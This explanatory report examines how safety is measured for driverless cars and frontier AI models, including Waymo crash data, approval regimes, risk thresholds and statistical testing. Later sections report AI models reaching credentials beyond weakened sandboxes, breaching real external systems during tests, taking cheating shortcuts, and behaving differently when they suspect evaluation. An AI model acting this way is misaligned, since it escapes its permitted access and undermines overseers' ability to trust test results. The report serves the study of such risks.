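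In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made this calculation for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would need 12.5 years. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the same fleet would need 225 years to demonstrate a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

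Less serious crashes are much easier to measure. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, an email to a mailing list of safety engineers, Bishop (2016) read from RAND's graph that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. He thought crashes might be the more important measure, since seat belts and airbags would still protect people in driverless cars.

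### Waymo's own figures

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
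|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo or comparison vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

The data on Waymo crashes come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required since 2021. The crash rates for human drivers come from police records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police. It counts every crash in which its vehicle made contact, whoever was at fault, unless the vehicle was legally parked.

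The advantage varies with the type of crash. At human rates, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. For rear-end injury crashes, the expected number was 169 and the actual number was 88. A driverless car can avoid hitting the car ahead, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

Waymo's own researchers developed these methods and published them in peer-reviewed journals. The company also publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, and 86% and 90%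 fewer than for drivers of recent car models.

### An outside count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison using the same federal crash reports and Waymo's published mileage, but handled minor crashes differently (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

Driverless car companies have had to report contacts so slight that a human driver would drive on. To allow for this difference, Waymo compares only the more serious crashes and adjusts the human injury rate upward. Teoh and colleagues instead read the descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Because the judgement is subjective, at least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they reached a decision.

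This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with an interval of 60% to 75%. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

That is almost the same reduction in injury crashes as Waymo's 82%, but it comes from very different crash rates. Waymo uses a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues use 1.49, partly because they average over whole urban areas and don't adjust for unreported crashes. They also count far fewer injury crashes for Waymo. The similar results make it unlikely that either method created the whole reduction, although both depend on Waymo's mileage figures.

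The choice of method matters more for individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while the IIHS figures work out to about 76% fewer. Counting all crashes that someone would report to the police, the IIHS study found only 35% fewer there. In Austin, the rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, but Waymo had driven too little there for the difference to mean much.

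Fewer people could get hurt in these crashes because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, which explains some of the reduction in injuries. Waymo points out that its figures for airbags, which open whether or not anyone is inside, show similar reductions.

### Which claims the miles support

There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on ordinary streets in these cities. The result for serious injuries also looks reliable, although it rests on very few crashes. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between roughly 85% and 99%.

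Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Its total is just under RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and at least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. With one death, RAND's figure rises to about 435 million miles.

A local benchmark leads to a different conclusion. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Against that benchmark, one fatal crash would show an improvement with 95% confidence, but two would not. The finding is too fragile to rely on because it depends on a single crash and on the choice of benchmark.

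The data cannot settle several other claims either:

- **The current software.** Waymo combines miles from every version it has used, because each version alone has too few. If an update made the cars worse, the total would hide it for some time.
- **Careful drivers.** The human rates include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Neither Waymo nor the IIHS treats beating this average as proof that a car is safe enough.
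- **Other conditions.** Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities get hardly any snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.
- **Rare situations.** A low average can hide a particular weakness. In 2026, the NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries.
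- **Other companies.** No national rule requires operators to report their mileage, and most publish little or none, so nobody outside can calculate their crash rates.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require the missing mileage and so can be done for every company that files reports. This can show that an unusually large share of a company's crashes happens at intersections, for example, but not whether its cars crash more often than human drivers do.

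### Three approval systems

US law does not require approval before a car goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection but not how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls after cars are on sale. Some states, including California, require a permit to operate driverless cars.

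Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle may drive itself only if the government has authorised it. The government must issue safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than the average for all drivers, which includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers, but it is harder to measure because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover. The Act sets no maximum crash rate. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

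The European Union uses type approval, in which a national authority examines a design before the manufacturer may sell it. Under rules adopted in 2022 for fully automated vehicles, the authority audits how the manufacturer manages safety, reviews its safety argument and has the vehicle tested. The original rules limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year.

| | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
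|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before use | The manufacturer, plus some states | The national government | A national approval authority |
| Standard for driving | No federal standard | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | No unreasonable risk compared with similar transport |
| Number | None | None in the Act | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as a guide |

The EU figure is only indicative, and manufacturers can propose another measure. It is stricter than the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at 30 miles per hour. Confirming the EU figure with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is 600 million miles, more than twice what Waymo has driven. An authority therefore has to decide mainly on the safety argument and tests of particular situations, then monitor how the cars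 perform on the road.

### What Cruise left out

Monitoring driverless cars on public roads works only if regulators learn what happened in a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

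Cruise employees met officials the next day. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but that nobody mentioned it aloud in the meetings. Those presenting intended to show it on video, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early crash reports to NHTSA.

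The California department obtained the full video about ten days later and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

The first impact was another driver's fault, so the shortened account made Cruise look almost blameless. The omitted part contained the evidence of a dangerous software error that could recur across the fleet. A regulator with direct access to the car's recordings could have seen this the next day, whatever Cruise's staff chose to mention. Similarly, Boeing's regulator did not learn of the ten-second simulator result.

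US regulators still depend heavily on companies' own descriptions of crashes. Companies must report certain crashes if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). But Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the published descriptions were redacted, some of them completely. They counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough for a possible police report, but could not calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage. They want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location and to prohibit them from redacting whole descriptions.

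Britain's Act goes further by creating inspectors who can investigate incidents involving automated vehicles, and by making it a crime for companies to withhold certain safety information or give false information.

### The TÜV Austria scheme

The inspection company TÜV Austria has worked with researchers since 2019 on a general method for certifying learned software. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, an audit catalogue that turns the broad duties in the EU's AI Act into criteria an auditor can test. The catalogue covers secure software development, ethics, data privacy and performance. The performance part has three main elements.

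The developer has to define the system's application domain statistically, which means describing its intended use precisely enough that someone could draw a random sample of cases. For an eye test, "people with diabetes" would be too vague. A better definition would specify the patients (adults with diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy, seen at certain kinds of clinic), the camera, and the operator's training. Such a definition is much harder to write for a general-purpose model, whose users can ask it almost anything.

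**Minimum performance based on risk.** The more harm a mistake could do, the better the system has to perform. For an eye test, the developer might set separate minimums for detecting mild and advanced disease, since missing an advanced case is worse.

**Tests on independently sampled data.** The test cases must come from the defined domain and must not have influenced the system's development. The usual formula then gives the number of cases needed. For example, about 300 random cases without an error are enough to show an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

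Schweighofer and colleagues report that developers often get these things wrong. One common problem is data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the system during training. For example, a developer might train an eye test on pictures of patients' left eyes and test it on the same patients' right eyes. The score would be too high because a person's two eyes tend to be alike. Schweighofer and colleagues also found poorly defined domains, neglected biases and missing checks for changes in the data after certification.

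IDx-DR's trial comes close to this scheme, with a narrow domain, thresholds fixed in advance and new patients. The clinics sought out people at higher risk, so the participants were not a simple random sample and the statisticians adjusted the specificity. Waymo's mileage gives good evidence of how its cars perform on the streets and in the weather where they have driven. It could not support a certificate for a city with snowy winters under a domain definition as strict as TÜV Austria's.

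## Numerical risk thresholds for advanced AI models

The eye-disease test had to meet performance thresholds that its maker discussed with the FDA before the trial. No regulator has set a comparable number for a frontier AI model, such as a maximum probability that it helps someone build a weapon. Laws and company policies do set thresholds for these models, but most are based on the computing used in training or on what the model can do.

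### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers can forecast the figure early, so the rule is easy to apply, but training compute is a poor guide to harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using compute thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models that need closer examination.

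A capability threshold is based on what a model can do in tests, such as breaking into a well-defended company network by itself. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards before going further. Most companies' safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks, use capability thresholds.

A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be, as aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour does. Koessler and colleagues note that in British nuclear regulation, the yearly risk that a plant kills a given member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

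The risk a model poses depends on who can use it as well as on what it can do. A model that can plan an attack on a power grid is a small danger if only 50 vetted researchers can use it and a much larger one if anyone can download it, but it would get the same score on a capability test in both cases.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by size (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident) but sets no maximum probability. Large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. In the EU, developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the regulator a framework. Under both systems, companies largely choose their own thresholds.

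### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider severe risks intolerable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

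They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (fully met). One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as cyberattacks. Commitments worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher gave the initial scores for risk governance, another gave those for all other criteria, and two more reviewed all the scores. The four groups of criteria count equally.

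| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
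| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

A company that matched the highest-scoring competitor on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Its lowest score would be 39%, on risk analysis, the group of criteria that includes thresholds.

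None of the 12 companies states a maximum probability of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI sets its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Without a probability, nobody can check whether a model is within such a limit, because any capable model has some chance of contributing to a disaster. The companies also set no numerical requirement for their safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the safeguards).

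Companies can also change some thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do, so one company's lower standards could justify another's. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft and removed them from the final version of August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests.

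The scores measure documents, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly, and a company whose threshold is far too high can still score well. SaferAI derived the criteria from its own earlier work and helped write the framework of G42, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had scored. The finding that no company stated a probability depends much less on the scorers' judgement than the rankings do.

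More recent decisions still rest on judgement. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the second of its biology thresholds. Graders had estimated that the work expert teams did with the model would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks how much higher the estimate would have had to be to change it.

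Anthropic also publishes risk estimates, but in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026) states that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model consistently pursuing goals its developer did not intend) is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose such misalignment always leads to an attempt at catastrophe, and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.4% if "very unlikely" means 1%, and 0.004% if it means 0.01%. Both readings are reasonable, and they differ by a factor of 100.

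### Proposals for explicit numbers

The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that nuclear operators have to show that the chance of a meltdown is on the order of one in a million per year, and argues that the limit for human extinction from AI should be far lower. Some heads of AI companies have publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Spread over 50 years, 10% is about 1 in 500 per year, or 2,000 times the nuclear figure.

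The comparison works well as an argument about priorities. But the nuclear figure comes from an analysis of one plant, with known components and failure rates, while the company heads were guessing about a whole technology. Nobody knows how to do this kind of analysis for a single AI model.

For this reason, Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds indirectly. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and work out which abilities would push the risk above the limit and which safeguards would bring it below. In day-to-day decisions, the company relies mainly on the resulting capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

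In a made-up example, 1,000 criminals try to break into hospital networks each year, and a successful attack costs $5 million on average. Society decides that an AI model may add at most $25 million a year to the damage. That equals five extra successful attacks, so the model may raise the criminals' success rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. If safeguards block 80% of misuse, the limit for the model without safeguards rises to 2.5 points. The company then needs a test that shows when a model gives that much help.

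Koessler and colleagues argue that explicit risk thresholds make it harder for companies to decide what is acceptable after seeing the results, and avoid locking in safeguards that may turn out to be wrong. But risk estimates are very unreliable, and a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones, as Boeing did when it multiplied its estimate by a convenient 1 in 1,000. Someone must also weigh harms against benefits, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do so. They also think that, for now, estimates should inform decisions but not settle them.

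SaferAI has tried to supply the missing estimates for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models, each dividing a type of attack into steps. Experts, and language models acting as experts, estimated how an AI system with a given test score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. A computer then drew many random combinations from the estimated ranges to show the uncertainty in the total. The inputs are still opinions, but they are written down with their uncertainty, so critics can challenge each one. They could not do this with the 10⁻¹¹ that AECL gave for the Therac-25 without explanation.

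### A certificate in two stages

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose testing the finished system directly against a numerical threshold. In the first stage, a public authority defines acceptable risk by setting the maximum failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs over which it must hold, ε. Levy and Perl stress that δ is a value judgement, like a speed limit, and that the developer must not choose it.

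In the second stage, statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA estimate the failure probability without looking inside the system. For a camera system that detects pedestrians, the test goes roughly as follows:

1. The tester picks pictures that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies of each, for example with added glare.
2. For each copy, the tester records the highest confidence the system gives to any wrong answer.
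3. If these values follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the tester calculates how much of the curve lies above the level that counts as a failure.
4. The tester averages the results over all the pictures and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is at most δ.

The third step lets the tester estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

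Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with automatic emergency braking and a δ of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but they do not certify a real system. Showing that a system meets this limit would be very hard. They calculate the sampling margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which needs −ln(1 − c) ÷ (2δ²) samples to reduce the margin to δ at confidence level c. At 99% confidence, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, or 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. The third step also lacks data, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, where a sample of ordinary size contains nothing to confirm that the curve still fits. The example also compares a probability per picture with a limit per hour, although a camera takes thousands of pictures an hour.

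The scheme is more practical with a much less strict δ, and separating the choice of δ from the test is a good idea however strict δ is. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scheme does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside ε, and that every significant update requires a new test. The bell-curve assumption often fails for language models when the tester adds typing errors, so the certificate would have no formal guarantee in those cases.

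### What three million clean trials would show

The simplest way to test a language model is to run it many times and look for bad outcomes. If n independent trials produce none, the formula for testing without failures gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the probability of a bad outcome per use. Showing that this probability is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials with no bad outcome.

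A popular model might handle a billion uses a day. If its true rate of bad outcomes were exactly one in a million uses, it would produce 1,000 a day, or 365,000 a year.

| Highest rate to allow | Clean trials needed | Expected events at a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 a day |
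| 1 in 365 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1 a year |

To show that a model can be expected to cause fewer than one event in a given period, a tester needs three times as many trials as the model has uses in that period. Aviation has the same problem, but airlines put a new type of airliner into service a few aircraft at a time, while a new AI model can have millions of users within days.

Running 3 million trials is affordable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $40 per million output tokens. At that price, a trial with 1,000 tokens each way costs about 5 cents, and 3 million trials cost about $144,000. Testing to a threshold of one in a billion would cost $144 million, and testing to a threshold of one expected event a year would cost more than $50 billion. Longer tasks, in which the model works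 by itself for hours, cost far more per trial. Someone or something also has to check every result.

1,000 events a day might be acceptable if each event is a rude reply, but not if each is a set of usable instructions for a biological weapon, even though most people who received the instructions would never act on them.

### The 3.1% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2

Companies publish measured rates of bad behaviour, but these are usually much higher than one in a million and come from very unusual conditions. In November 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in sandboxes (isolated environments that limit which files and networks a model can reach) that testers had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and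 less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

Researchers at Anthropic built one such test, Siren. Each scenario gives the model a routine task and puts something outside the sandbox that would help finish it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. A Chinese-language report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), adds that the test had more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of flawed sandbox, with the commercial products' safeguards switched off. It separates reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable justification. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models used it without reasonable justification in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios. The 3.1% is probably the rate for the second category, not the rate of attempted escapes or of clear misconduct.

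The figure estimates how often this version of the model used outside items in this set of scenarios. It is useful for comparing models on the same test. The fall from 39% is much too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% could easily be due to chance.

The 3.1% figure measures how often the model takes advantage of a situation like a Siren scenario, where the sandbox is broken and something tempting lies outside it. Most ordinary uses involve no such situation, so multiplying 3.1% by a billion daily uses to get 31 million incidents a day is not a valid estimate. The rate in ordinary use is the chance that such a situation arises multiplied by the chance that the model takes advantage of it. If one use in 100,000 were like a Siren scenario, the rate would be 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about 310 incidents a day. The 1 in 100,000 is invented, and nobody has published a real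 figure. Product safeguards would lower the result, while a kind of temptation missing from the test could raise it.

Even a perfect score would leave a fairly loose upper bound on the true rate. When the testers combined three protections, including clear instructions about the sandbox's limits, unjustified use fell to 0% for five of the models. With 1,700 independent scenarios, a 0% result rules out only rates above about 0.18%, which is 1,800 times one in a million.

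### Open-ended use, attackers and updates

The trials in any statistical test have to resemble real use, but a general-purpose model gets requests that nobody foresaw. Levy and Perl cite research in which even minor changes in wording or format made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

Real uses are not independent either, so an average rate does not show how many bad outcomes could happen at once. If an app sends the same faulty instructions to a model on behalf of 10 million customers, one weakness can cause millions of bad outcomes on the same day.

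Attackers cause a more basic problem, because they don't choose prompts at random. If a prompt produces dangerous instructions once in 1,000 attempts, a random sample of 3 million prompts may never include it, but someone who finds it and sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the instructions at least once. If that person publishes the prompt, others can do the same. The failure rate then depends on how hard people search, which no sample of past use can measure. Aircraft certification deals mostly with accidental failures, so its numbers are of little use against attackers.

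Models are also updated often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and version 5.1 followed in September and version 5.2 on 9 November. This schedule leaves enough time to run 3 million short trials of each version, but not to gain long experience with any of them. Evidence about one version may also be of little use for judging the next. On Siren, unjustified use of outside items fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for 5.1 and at most 1.6% for 5.2.

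### Models that suspect a test

Given the same inputs, an autopilot behaves the same in a test as in flight, but a language model may detect signs that a situation is artificial and act differently as a result. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

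If a model can recognise tests, a clean test record could lose most of its value. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of trials and always behaves well when it does. Then only 4% of 3 million trials, or 120,000, are informative. The upper bound on the rate of bad outcomes rises from one in a million to 3 ÷ 120,000, or 1 in 40,000. At a billion uses a day, the possible number of bad outcomes rises from 1,000 to 25,000 a day. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

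That is the worst case, because a model can consider that something might be a test without believing it, and may behave the same either way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more direct measure from Anthropic, which examined the model's internal activity during a behavioural audit. Suspicion of being tested appeared to influence a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little about how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the safety results look too good, or by how much.

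A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, and sometimes told them it was part of a benchmark of their behaviour. Fable 5.2 (the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards) took a shortcut in 34% of attempts without this statement and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and it covers a single environment. But if other tests had the same effect as the statement did on Fable 5.2, the true rate would be about five times the measured one.

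Developers can reply that models may also suspect tests in ordinary use, and behave well there for the same reason. They can also build tests from real tasks, which look less artificial. Both replies are plausible but need measurements to support them. Repeating experiments like peralice's across many tasks would give a correction factor, but only for models that don't recognize the comparison itself as a test.

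### Estimating rare behaviour without a billion trials

Testers can sometimes estimate the risk of a dangerous answer before seeing one. A language model chooses its answers partly at random, so a prompt that gave a safe answer may still have had a small chance of giving a dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates this chance for each prompt in a test. It finds that the highest chances in a sample grow predictably as the sample gets larger, and it uses this trend to predict the highest chances among many more prompts. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as were tested.

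Butler and Finelli showed that extrapolating a trend in software testing can give badly wrong results, but Jones and colleagues checked their own forecasts against larger samples. On this evidence, a test of a million prompts could support a forecast for a billion, which is one day of use in the example above. The forecast still assumes that future prompts come from the same mix, so it doesn't cover attackers who find a new kind of prompt or a model that behaves well only during tests.

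Another approach is to search for inputs that are likely to cause the bad outcome, then correct the estimate for having chosen them on purpose. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that this gave better estimates than ordinary random sampling. The tests used very small language models with precisely defined inputs, conditions far from those of a commercial product.

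Developers can also count events in real use, where the operational profile is by definition the correct one. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took one group of unwanted actions to complete users' tasks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That is a low rate for a test, but a billion completions a day could still produce up to 100,000 such actions daily.

Estimating an incident rate requires finding the incidents and dividing by the right total. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had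 missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million. If one transcript counted as one flight hour, that would be below aviation's limit for hazardous failures. But most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to cause such an incident. Among the 141,000 transcripts in the first search, the rate was 1 in 47,000, about 2,500 times higher. All four incidents also came from tests that one partner built with the same kind of configuration mistake, so neither rate can be used to predict how often future mistakes will occur.

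## Safety cases and mathematical guarantees for AI models

Test results alone cannot show that a frontier model is safe to release, so a developer can combine them with other evidence in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that British regulators required for Sizewell B. A more ambitious proposal would have developers prove mathematically that harm is unlikely.

### What a safety case contains

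A safety case begins with a claim about the real world. In Jackson's radiotherapy example, the claim should be that the patient does not receive an excessive dose. A claim that the software computes the beam settings correctly is too narrow, because the machine could still burn the patient even if the settings were computed correctly.

An argument divides this claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each one. For a machine like the repaired Therac-25, one smaller claim might be that a hardware circuit shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and the evidence might be a record of 500 tests. The argument also has to include a reason to believe that 500 tests in a workshop show the circuit will work in a clinic. Bloomfield and Rushby separate the claim about what engineers measured from the claim that is useful, and want a stated theory to connect the two.

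They regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in this work. As a remedy, they ask authors to add "defeaters", specific reasons why part of the argument may be wrong. For the circuit, one defeater is that a huge dose might overwhelm its sensor, as happened to the Therac-25's dose instruments. The authors must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk, and keep the refuted ones on file so that a reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.

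Jackson compares a good case to a mathematical proof, which is hard to construct but easy to check. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives a rule of thumb that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as constructing it.

### From British reactors to software

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Regulations in 1992 extended the requirement for them to offshore oil and gas installations. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links goals to evidence. British rules often set a goal and let the company choose the method, so the company needs a way to show that its method is good enough.

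The National Research Council recommended a similar approach for software in the United States, and summed it up as explicit claims, evidence and expertise. In an explicit claim, the developer states what the software will do, under which conditions and how dependably, preferably with a number. The evidence must concern the software itself and not only the process that produced it. Developers may choose their own methods, but they need expertise to choose well.

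The council's committee counted people as parts of the system. If an aircraft is safe only when pilots respond in a certain way, the safety case needs evidence about their training and how often they make mistakes. Boeing had no such evidence when it allowed pilots four seconds to correct MCAS.

The committee also warned that developers usually cannot construct a case after finishing the software, and that some systems may be impossible to build to the required standard. Jackson, whose article is based on the committee's study, gives an example of an unrealistic claim. The FAA wanted an air traffic control system that would be out of action for no more than three seconds a year. Collecting the data to confirm this would have taken ten years. The FAA later relaxed the limit to five minutes and cancelled the system after spending several billion dollars.

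### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed 18 months earlier. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

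Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team had written the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's main finding, according to an extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, was that a carefully prepared safety case would have identified the fire risks from the hot duct and the refuelling equipment, and the aircraft would not have been lost.

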